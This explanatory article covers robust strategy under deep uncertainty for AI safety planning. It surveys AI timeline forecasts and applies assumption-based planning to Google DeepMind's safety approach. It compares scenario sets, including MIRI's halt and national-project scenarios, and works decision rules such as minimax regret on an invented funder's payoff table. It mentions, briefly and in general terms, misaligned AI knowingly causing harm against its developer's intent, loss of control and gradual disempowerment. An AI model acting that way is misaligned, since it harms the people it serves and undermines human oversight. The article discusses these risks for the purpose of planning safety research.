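# Robust strategy under changing conditions: planning for several possible futures

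## Why one forecast is not enough to plan on

Robust strategy is a way of planning for conditions that cannot be predicted. A robust plan has to do acceptably well in many possible futures, including some unlikely ones, whereas an ordinary plan aims at the one future its author thinks most likely. The methods come from decision theory and operations research, and planners of water supply, transport and climate policy have applied them most. They also suit the AI safety research community, which tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, because since 2020 that community has repeatedly revised its forecasts and the companies and governments it deals with have changed course.

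### Known odds, contested odds and deep uncertainty

A life insurer with a hundred thousand customers does not know which of them will die next year, but it can closely estimate how many will from a mortality table. It has known odds and can plan on the average. If one pollster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and another gives the same candidate 60%, the odds are contested. The pollsters still agree on what winning means, which data matter and when the result will be known, so more polling can bring their estimates closer together.

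*Deep uncertainty* is harder to deal with. The parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the futures are, and they have no shared method for settling the matter before somebody has to decide. AI forecasting seems to involve this kind of uncertainty. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The field also has no stock of resolved forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against. The effects of actions are just as unclear, since nobody can say with much confidence how far a given research grant lowers the danger.

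A *future* is one way the world could develop, described in enough detail to judge how well each option would do. "AI advances quickly" is too vague to qualify. "By the end of 2028 one company can run its AI research without human researchers, two rivals are six months behind, and no government has stepped in" comes much closer, because a planner can consider what a five-year grant would be worth in that world.

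A *strategy* is a course of action, including any changes the planner commits to in advance. Suppose a foundation can fund two kinds of AI safety research: tests of today's models, which yield results within a year, and basic theory, which takes about ten years. One strategy is to spend all the money on tests. Another is to split the money and review the split once AI systems do most AI research.

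A *robust strategy* performs acceptably compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. If the hypothetical foundation spends everything on theory and AI systems take over AI research within two years, its money will have achieved almost nothing. If it spends everything on tests and that doesn't happen until 2045, it will have paid for testing models that nobody uses any more. Splitting the money would probably be tolerable in both futures, though not the best choice in either. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi judges AI plans in a similar way. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback.

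### Where the methods come from

Statisticians wrote the first formal rules for choosing without probabilities. In the 1940s Abraham Wald ranked options by their worst possible result, and in 1951 Leonard Savage ranked them by how far each could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Both rules use a list of possible futures but not their probabilities. In 1954 Savage made the best-known case against doing without probabilities. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet a handful of consistency conditions behaves as if they had given every future a probability and picked the option with the highest average payoff. But the theorem applies to one person, so it doesn't give a common set of probabilities to a funding board whose members hold six different sets.

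In the 1990s, Steven Bankes, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND stopped using computer models to make best predictions and began running them many times under different assumptions, to find those under which a policy would fail. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) describe an example in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*. They used a simplified model of the world's economy, population and environment, in which growing population and wealth raise pollution and new technology lowers it. They tested near-term policies, including a market in pollution permits, in a large number of computer-generated futures, some with abrupt changes in technology or in what people value. Then they identified the groups of futures in which a policy did badly and used them to suggest improvements. The model is too simple to provide evidence about real pollution, but the example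 shows how planners can ask which actions now hold up best across many futures instead of asking what will happen.

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that, under deep uncertainty, advice given as predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

### The AI safety community and its forecasts

The AI safety research community is loosely defined. It includes safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, non-profit institutes (METR and Apollo Research test AI systems, Epoch AI tracks trends), government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, university researchers, and the philanthropists and public agencies who fund much of the work. Many of these people plan around a *timeline*, a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters use several quite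 different levels, so it matters a good deal which one a timeline refers to.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, show how much one team's timelines can change. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses during 2027 from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Its revised model of December 2025 put automated coding at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034, about four years later than the old model, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026). The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own dates were earlier than the model's, moved his median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather dismiss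 its human software engineers than give up AI help with coding. By August, his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

A larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. They all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers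 without AI.

The new estimate deserves some caution. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, its figure covers one company, and the forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Even so, it is a striking change from earlier in the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026) measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised that to about 75%. By November the group thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

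Other forecasters give quite different dates. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a long-running public question with some 1,700 forecasters. According to a mirror of the question with the same title, the criteria require, among other things, a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out with difficult questions. In August 2025 the median forecast was July 2032, with the middle half of the probability running from November 2027 to December 2041. The median had barely moved by March 2026.

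The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year they will agree if they do. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, the institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

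| Forecaster and date | Level of AI | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, no deliberate slowdown | 2027; separate methods give February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (one median per author) |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | First general AI system | September 2032 |
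| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI by the panel's own judgement, if before 2100 | 2050 (median expert) |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |

The Metaculus figure comes from a copy of the page that the Longterm Wiki saved.

Definitions explain part of the gap. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years. The 2026 *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee complains that it is unclear how anyone will judge whether the prediction came true a year from now. But people also disagree about the same milestone when they have the same evidence. Zvi read METR's report too, and he puts the chance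 of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

A good recent record is not enough reason to plan on one forecaster's dates alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had expected only slightly faster progress. Todd's own predictions were also too slow. These results are a decent reason to give the early dates in the table more weight than the panel's median would suggest, but a weak reason to drop the late ones, because eighteen months of guesses about the next step in capability only weakly test whether anyone can date the full automation of research. *Shrinking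 AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, finds that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seems especially reliable.

### What the median year leaves out

Even if a planner relies on one forecaster, a single year is a poor summary of what that person believes. Ord (2026) shows this in *Broad Timelines* with Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast dates from early 2026, before that year's revisions were complete. Its distribution peaked at 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

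So the curve climbs fast and then trails off for decades. One reason, according to an exchange on the AI Futures Project's site, is that growth in computing power and research staff is projected to slow over time, so if AI does not arrive during the years of rapid growth, the probability of its arrival is spread over many slower years. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

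The median is the right number under one particular condition, that being late costs as much as being early. Say a project has to be ready when AI arrives, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that AI arrives by date $t$. Each year of lateness costs $a$ and each year of earliness costs $b$. Moving the completion date $r$ slightly later adds lateness in proportion to $aF(r)$ and saves earliness in proportion to $b(1-F(r))$. The best date is where these cancel:

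$$F(r) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a=b$ this gives the median, which is 2030 on Kokotajlo's figures. If, to use a made-up ratio, being late is nine times as bad as being early, the best date is the one with 10% of the probability before it, which is 2027. If being early is nine times as bad as being late, perhaps because the work goes stale, the best date is the one with 90% before it, some time after 2050. The forecast is the same in all three cases, but the best date moves by more than twenty years because it also depends on how bad each error is, which the forecast doesn't include.

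Medians can also make forecasters seem to agree more than they do. In Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 figures, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead both gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and their medians were fourteen months apart. But Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Halstead's forecast didn't reach 90% until January 2050.

Ord also thinks that when a forecaster names a year, most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. Forecasters can still use probabilities, and Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. But the resulting distribution is wide, so a plan still has to work across many possible years.

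### What a date does not tell a planner

Even if planners knew the correct date, they would know little about the world on that date. Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a burst bubble may have taken out the present leaders, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Planners also can't tell from a date what any action would change. As Sarma and colleagues put it, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would shift that chance.

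Conditions of this kind can change within months, and in 2026 several did. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues thought AI companies might be reluctant to share figures on how far AI had automated their research. By November Anthropic had published a graph of this, and Lifland and colleagues were extrapolating from it. A commenter under Ord's essay held that AI companies' structures do not allow them to slow down by choice. In October OpenAI said it would no longer train its models on the live internet, citing significant risks, according to the news items in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That counts against the commenter's claim in its unqualified form, though giving up one way of training is far short of stopping.

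Also in October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by 4 November. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or alter it. AI Forecast Ledger records that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Whatever one thinks about timelines, a plan that relies on a few companies keeping control of the strongest models now looks weaker. The invented foundation would have to ask whether tests inside those companies still cover the models that matter.

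### When one forecast will do

One forecast is enough for a lot of planning. If the foundation can cancel a grant after six months and lose very little, it may as well act on its best guess and correct the guess later. One forecast is also enough where the uncertainty is narrow. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing among the inputs that have real predictive value, so a team ordering computers for next spring might be in this position. And if one option is best in every future, as protecting the foundation's own files from theft probably is, the foundation can choose it without knowing how likely each future is.

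The choice between tests and theory meets none of these conditions. A ten-year theory programme that loses its funding in year three may leave little behind, the relevant forecasts differ by decades, and neither option is better in every future. Waiting for better forecasts does not solve the problem either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. In the exchange on the AI Futures Project's site, the forecasters say that another year of data should on average narrow their range of dates for when coding will be automated, but could easily widen it, especially if the date seems to be getting further away.

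## Stating the decision and choosing the futures

Before the invented foundation can look for a robust strategy, it has to write down what it is deciding and which futures might undermine the choice. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes starting from a proposed decision and testing it against many futures, whereas planners often start with a forecast and work forward to a decision. Starting from the decision saves work because planners need to treat two futures separately only if some option would do noticeably better in one than in the other.

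### Four lists

So far the foundation has had two options, tests of today's models and basic theory. Real funders have more, so we will assume it can pay for four kinds of work, with grants starting in January 2027. The first is urgent work on present systems, which includes the tests and gives results within a year. The second is projects of three to five years, which might turn an early technique for inspecting a model's internal workings into a dependable tool. The third is work on long-term foundations, such as a mathematical theory of how AI systems come to have goals, which takes about ten years. The fourth is general capacity, which means training researchers and paying for computers and institutions that any later project can use.

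Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, frame a decision with four lists, which they label X, L, R and M. The foundation's might look like this:

- Uncertainties (X) affect the result, but the foundation can't control them. They include the arrival date of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution), the willingness of companies to let outsiders test their models, and the spending of other funders.
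- Levers (L) are the available actions: how much of the budget goes to each kind of work, how long the grants run and when the foundation reviews them.
- Relationships (R) connect the levers and the uncertainties to results. How long does a project take to produce something usable? Do AI companies adopt it? Does a finding about today's models hold for their successors?
- Measures (M) are the standards by which the foundation will judge the results.

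Whether an item is a lever or an uncertainty depends on who is deciding. Access for outside testers is an uncertainty for a small foundation, a lever for the companies, and partly a lever for a government that could require it. This matters when planners borrow someone else's scenarios, because an author writing for governments may treat something as a choice when a funder can only prepare for it.

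The measures are probably the hardest list for this foundation to fill in. It wants to know how much each grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can observe that. It can observe whether a developer used a grant's results before transformative AI arrived, and whether the people trained under the grant still work in the field. These are only stand-ins, and they can conflict, since a grant that trains many researchers may produce nothing that a developer uses. Combining them into one score at the start would hide the conflict.

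### Finding the assumptions in a plan

Someone who already has a plan can find the important uncertainties by asking what would have to be true for the plan to work. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a procedure for this, which RAND developed for the US Army. Army planners were projecting trends to work out what doctrine the Army would need thirty years ahead. This had been reasonable during the Cold War but became much less so when the Soviet Union collapsed.

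The planners first list the plan's assumptions, meaning the assertions about the future that underlie it. They then identify which assumptions are *load-bearing*, meaning that the planners would have to change the plan significantly if the assumption were false. Dewar uses this term in his own book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). An assumption is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could overturn it within the life of the plan. Dewar's example is a dinner for two. The assumption that the other person is free that evening is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

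For every assumption that is load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners write down three things. A *signpost* is an observable fact they watch because it bears on the assumption. A *shaping action* makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a *hedging action* limits the loss if it fails. If the dinner depends on an unreliable car, repairing the car is a shaping action and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is a hedging action.

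Hedging actions take more thought because planners have to imagine that a possible failure has already happened. Dewar and his co-authors recommend writing a plausible scenario in which the assumption has failed, then asking what the organisation would wish it had done earlier.

Assumptions are dangerous when nobody has written them down. In late 2000 Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. He was surprised, but agreed to look at a couple of possible downturns. The downturn came before the company had finished. Dewar suggests showing the list of assumptions to an outsider and explaining that these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of, so that the outsider can add any that seemed too obvious to mention.

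### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI is a good one to try this on, because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states its assumptions and the conclusions drawn from each. The plan covers misuse by people and misalignment, which the paper defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It focuses on "Exceptional AGI", a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

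Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about timelines and find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, which is a weaker claim than predicting it. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures that a developer could quickly add to its current way of training models. If 2030 passes without such AI, the measures will still work. The loss would be the research that the plan leaves out because it might take too long. They recommend hedging against this with longer-term bets on agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), the science of deep learning and formal methods.

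A lot more depends on their assumption of continuity, which is that general capabilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test safety measures as they go and put off the problems of much stronger systems. Sudden gains are tolerable if they are rare, not too large, and each confined to a narrow skill. In one study they cite, researchers used a twentieth of the final model's computing power to predict the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Single tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched the literature on sudden gains and found a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90%. The two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute.

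The assumption doesn't limit progress per year. The recent speed-up at Anthropic doesn't contradict it, because METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, and research done by AI counts as an input. But counting AI research as an input also makes the assumption hard to check, because telling a jump from an acceleration then requires measuring how much research the AI systems contribute, and METR's figures are still rough.

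Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will keep building AI in broadly the present way, by scaling up computing power and data for systems that learn and search. This assumption could fail in two ways. If the present approach stops producing progress, much of their research loses its relevance, but there is also much less danger, and they say the plan fails "relatively gracefully". If a new approach replaces it, many of their plans no longer apply and they would have to start again. A planner who listed only "the present approach ends" would miss the difference between these two futures.

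Their approach to misuse relies on dangerous capabilities appearing in centrally developed frontier models, where a developer can restrict who uses them. They worry that such capabilities might instead emerge from combinations of parts that anyone can reproduce. Published weights, such as those Moonshot promised for Kimi K3.1 Pro, cause a similar problem even when one company built the model, because the company can't restrict or monitor what people do with their own copies.

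The table applies Dewar's three questions to these assumptions. Entries in italics are suggestions that go beyond what Shah and colleagues propose.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | *Measured automation of AI research* | *None wanted* | Long-term bets such as agent foundations |
| No large jumps relative to inputs | *New models scoring far above forecasts from smaller ones* | *Smaller increases in computing power between models* | Wider safety margins |
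| The present approach stays dominant | *Growth in the largest training runs, about fourfold a year up to 2024* | *None wanted* | *Safety work that does not depend on how a system was trained* |
| Dangerous capabilities stay where developers can restrict them | *Gap between the best open-weight and closed models* | Common standards among developers, and security for weights | Using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly |

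Two of the assumptions have no shaping action because a safety team has no reason to want one. Speeding up AI to keep a plan for early arrival relevant would be perverse. Dewar and his co-authors allow for this by having planners first decide whether a change in the assumption would be for the better. If it would, they also count an action that makes the assumption fail as shaping, such as a deliberate slowdown of AI.

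Shah and colleagues come close to naming a signpost. They put off the problem of goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns, because AI systems in April 2025 seemed poor at learning new skills as they worked. They ask researchers to keep monitoring that ability, and anyone using the plan now would have to recheck it before putting the problem off further.

### Ways of building a set of futures

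Planners can produce a set of futures by supposing that each load-bearing assumption fails in turn. Dewar counts this among the method's strengths, because these futures are bound to be relevant to the organisation, whereas scenarios from outside consultants are often hard to connect with its decisions. For DeepMind, they would include a new way of building AI and a sudden general jump in ability. But these futures come from one plan's assumptions, so people who are comparing several plans, or don't have one yet, need futures that don't depend on any particular plan.

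A *two-axis grid* is the simplest way to choose the futures. The planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most, take two extremes of each and describe the four resulting worlds. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly rich countries, has published a set of AI trajectories to 2030 that could supply one axis. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that they range from plateau and slowdown to continued or accelerated progress. The OECD based them on trends and on maps of what drives progress. It did not assign them probabilities, and it found the evidence too weak to rule any of them out.

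For the foundation, a useful second axis might be whether outsiders can access the strongest models. If progress is fast and the models are closed, its testers depend on the companies' permission. If progress is slow and the models are open, the testers can study near-frontier systems for years without asking anyone. Pace alone would not separate these two situations as clearly. The grid is easy to remember and discuss in a meeting, but it leaves out every factor that is not on an axis.

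In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios for AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to stop AI development. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, and later stop frontier development until it can safely resume. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with companies in the lead and little government intervention. In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

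A planner who sorts these futures by strong or weak government involvement and by cooperation or rivalry needs a third factor. The US National Project and Threat of Sabotage both combine strong government involvement with rivalry, yet Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in the former and medium in the latter. The difference depends largely on whether rivals can see into one another's projects and disrupt them.

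This leads to *combinations of several factors*. The planners list the factors, give each a few values, write out every combination and remove those that contradict themselves. Three factors with two values each give eight combinations, including some that Barnett and Scher do not name, such as companies agreeing limits among themselves while governments stay out of it. Crossing their four scenarios with the OECD's four rates of progress gives sixteen, at least three of which are contradictory. A worldwide halt rules out both continued and accelerated progress at the frontier, and Threat of Sabotage rules out acceleration because slow development is part of its definition. The remaining combinations, up to thirteen, are still a lot for people to discuss, so the planners would keep the handful that best distinguish between their options and leave larger sets to a computer.

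A combination also describes the world at only a single point in time. Barnett and Scher expect the world to move between their scenarios, perhaps from Light-Touch to a National Project and then to a halt, and a funder may care about the order. A *detailed narrative* such as *AI 2027* gives that order. It follows one company and has two endings, depending on whether the company slows down. A reader can check whether each grant would produce results before a particular month in the story. The dates also let people grade the story against real events, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. The drawback is that a detailed narrative takes long and careful work but covers only one or two paths.

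A funder with limited staff would probably do best to start with a small set of combinations and add a narrative for any future in which the order of events would change a grant.

### Where sets of futures go wrong

Many sets vary only the arrival date and keep the same companies, methods and governments in every future. Even a date for the full automation of AI research leaves open what happens next. Shah and colleagues use a simple model to explore this. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $c$ a fixed stock of computing power. Once AI does all the research on AI software, the research effort is $cA$, and efficiency grows as

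$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ reflects how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ reflects how fast new ideas become harder to find. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If $\lambda$ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. Shah and colleagues report estimates by Erdil and colleagues that put $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, though not significantly so. The model overestimates the speed of progress by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by ignoring the growth of computing power. Two futures with the same date for automated research can therefore look very different two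 years later, and a planner may need to include both.

Another fault is to keep only the futures that everyone is comfortable with. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how this happened with the US Defense Department's official planning scenarios. All the armed services had to negotiate and approve them, which was slow and costly. Afterwards nobody wanted to add a condition that might make one service's programme look bad, so uncertainties that the negotiation hadn't covered were left out. Dewar gives an older case from 1940, when a group of American officers met to imagine events that could lead to war and dismissed out of hand a suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air.

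Some futures are uncomfortable for AI safety organisations too. A team that tests models inside companies may not want to discuss a world in which the strongest models are free to download, and a theory group may not want to discuss one in which AI systems do the theory better in 2028. Published sets of scenarios can be comfortable in less obvious ways. Barnett and Scher are not optimists, but they acknowledge that their diagram of how the scenarios lead into one another assumes the world avoids catastrophe at every step. They also favour the Off Switch and Halt scenario, and they rate its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low. Someone using the set to test a plan should add a halt that breaks down after five years, perhaps because one country has been cheating.

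Vivid stories cause a different problem, because readers easily mistake detail for likelihood. Each added detail can only make a story less probable. If a narrative has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole sequence is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. An unlikely future can still be a useful test of a plan, but it should not get most of the budget just because it is the best written.

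Stories also tend to favour dramatic events over slow change, so they are likely to omit *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence to AI little by little without any single system rebelling. Shah and colleagues leave it out of their plan on the better grounds that it needs a separate approach, but a funder who borrowed only their list of risks would miss it too.

Planners can't list futures they haven't imagined, and Dewar concedes that his method can't find every way for a plan to fail. They can partly address this by describing a future by its effect on the plan and leaving the cause open. The foundation could ask what it would do if no result about today's models held true in 2029. It doesn't need to predict the cause to see that money tied up in five-year testing contracts would be hard to get back.

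### The foundation's three futures

The invented foundation settles on three futures and gives each some features besides a date.

In the early future, transformative AI arrives in mid-2029. As in the earlier example, one company automates its AI research by the end of 2028, with two rivals close behind and no government involved. Training methods resemble today's, so urgent work on present systems still applies. When transformative AI arrives, even the shortest of the three-to-five-year projects is six months from finishing.

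In the middle future it arrives in 2034. Open-weight models are nearly as strong as closed ones, and several governments require tests before release. The three-to-five-year projects ended between 2030 and 2032, so developers have had some time to adopt the results, but the work on long-term foundations is still about three years from finishing.

In the late future, it arrives in 2045. Progress stalled around 2030 and resumed a decade later with different methods and mostly different companies. The tests from 2027 are only of historical interest, the foundations have been ready since about 2037, and researchers who trained on the early grants now run laboratories.

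The foundation has not assigned payoffs to these futures yet, and the set has a weakness. Each future ties its date to one set of conditions, so none has AI arriving early under a government project, for example. The late future is the most doubtful of the three, because it assumes an ordinary stall and AI could also be late if governments halt it. Barnett and Scher think the world might need decades of dedicated research before it could safely end a halt, and in that case long-term foundations might determine whether it ever ends. After an ordinary stall, the same work might matter much less. The foundation keeps three futures so that its board can hold them in mind, and records a halt as a variant to test on whichever strategy it prefers.

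## Choosing a decision rule

The hypothetical foundation has four options and three possible futures, but it still needs a rule for choosing an option based on the table of payoffs. Four rules are commonly used, and each can lead to a different choice from the same table.

### Four rules on one table

Suppose the foundation's staff score each kind of work from 0 to 12 in each future, where 0 means that the money achieved nothing. Urgent work gets 10 in the early future, where developers still use today's methods, and 2 in the late one. Work on foundations gets 1 in the early future and 12 in the late one. General capacity gets 4 in every future, since trained people and computers are always useful but solve nothing by themselves. The scores, like the foundation, are invented. The most debatable is the 7 for work on foundations in the middle future. That work would still be about three years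 from finished, but the staff assume that developers could use partial results.

One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose a dominated option, and says the hard part is choosing among the rest. None of the foundation's options dominates another, so it still has to choose among all of them. In the formulas below, $w(a,s)$ is the payoff of option $a$ in future $s$.

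*Expected value* multiplies each payoff by the probability of its future and picks the option with the highest total:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,w(a,s)$$

One board member leans towards early AI and gives the three futures probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Urgent work then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.9, the highest total. A colleague who leans towards later AI, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, gets 7.8 for foundations and 4.8 for urgent work.

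*Maximin* ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_a \min_s w(a,s)$$

General capacity never pays less than 4, and every other option pays less than that somewhere, so maximin picks capacity.

*Minimax regret* compares each payoff with the best one available in the same future. The shortfall is the *regret*, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

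$$\min_a \max_s \left[\max_b w(b,s) - w(a,s)\right]$$

The best payoff in the early future is 10, so the three-to-five-year projects have a regret of 7 there. Their regret is 0 in the middle future and 4 in the late one. Their largest regret is 7, which is smaller than the largest regret of any other option in the table, so the rule selects them.

*Robust satisficing* needs a floor $t$ that counts as good enough. It picks the option that reaches the floor in the most futures:

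$$\max_a \left|\{s : w(a,s) \ge t\}\right|$$

With a floor of 3, capacity and the projects pass in all three futures, while urgent work and foundations each fail in one. The board has to choose between capacity and the projects on other grounds, because the rule leaves them tied.

| Option | Early | Middle | Late | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Expected value at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
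|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Foundations | 1 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| General capacity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Three-to-five-year projects | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

People sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk*, though the two agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best available payoff is the same in every future. Each regret is then that payoff minus the option's payoff, so the option with the highest minimum payoff also has the smallest maximum regret. The two rules disagree for the foundation, which is possible because its best payoffs differ across futures (10, 7 and 12).

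The rules also require different information from the staff who write the scores. Maximin and a floor use only the order of the payoffs, whereas expected value and regret also use the size of the gaps between them. Those gaps are hard to estimate when nobody can observe what a grant was worth. Under minimax regret, the case for the projects depends on a difference of one or two points in a guess about 2045. If the staff had given foundations 11 in the late future, capacity and the projects would have tied with a largest regret of 7. At 10, the rule would have picked capacity.

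### An option that changes the choice between two others

A fifth option would be a crash programme that places safety researchers inside the leading company for the last months before transformative AI. It is worth 12 in the early future and nothing in the other two. Neither board member would choose it, since its expected value is 6.0 for the early-leaning member and 2.4 for the late-leaning one. Its worst payoff is the lowest in the table, its maximum regret is the highest, and it falls below the floor of 3 in two futures.

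Still, the best payoff in the early future is now 12 instead of 10, which raises the projects' regret there from 7 to 9 and capacity's from 6 to 8. Capacity's largest regret is still 8, because it already had that regret in the late future. Minimax regret therefore now picks capacity over the projects, although neither option's payoffs have changed.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954 because he thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. Decision theorists call his condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Expected value, maximin and a fixed floor all meet it, because each option's score depends only on its own payoffs.

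The original table has the same problem, even without the crash programme. If the board compares only foundations and the projects, foundations win because their largest regret is 2, while that of the projects is 4. Foundations also beat each of the other two options when compared with them one at a time. But when the board compares all four options together, foundations come third, because urgent work raises the standard for measuring regret in the early future. Urgent work comes last. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which deals with infrastructure investment, also finds that such failures are very widespread when planners use regret.

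This is a practical worry for a funder because someone has to draw up the list of options. A staff member who preferred capacity could get it chosen by adding the crash programme to that list.

The economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He notes that Chernoff stated his intuition in a single passage without further argument, although some modern theorists, such as Ken Binmore, share it. Manski argues that independence of irrelevant alternatives is not a virtue in itself, so violating it is no reason to dismiss minimax regret. He also finds the rule attractive in practice because a choice whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every future.

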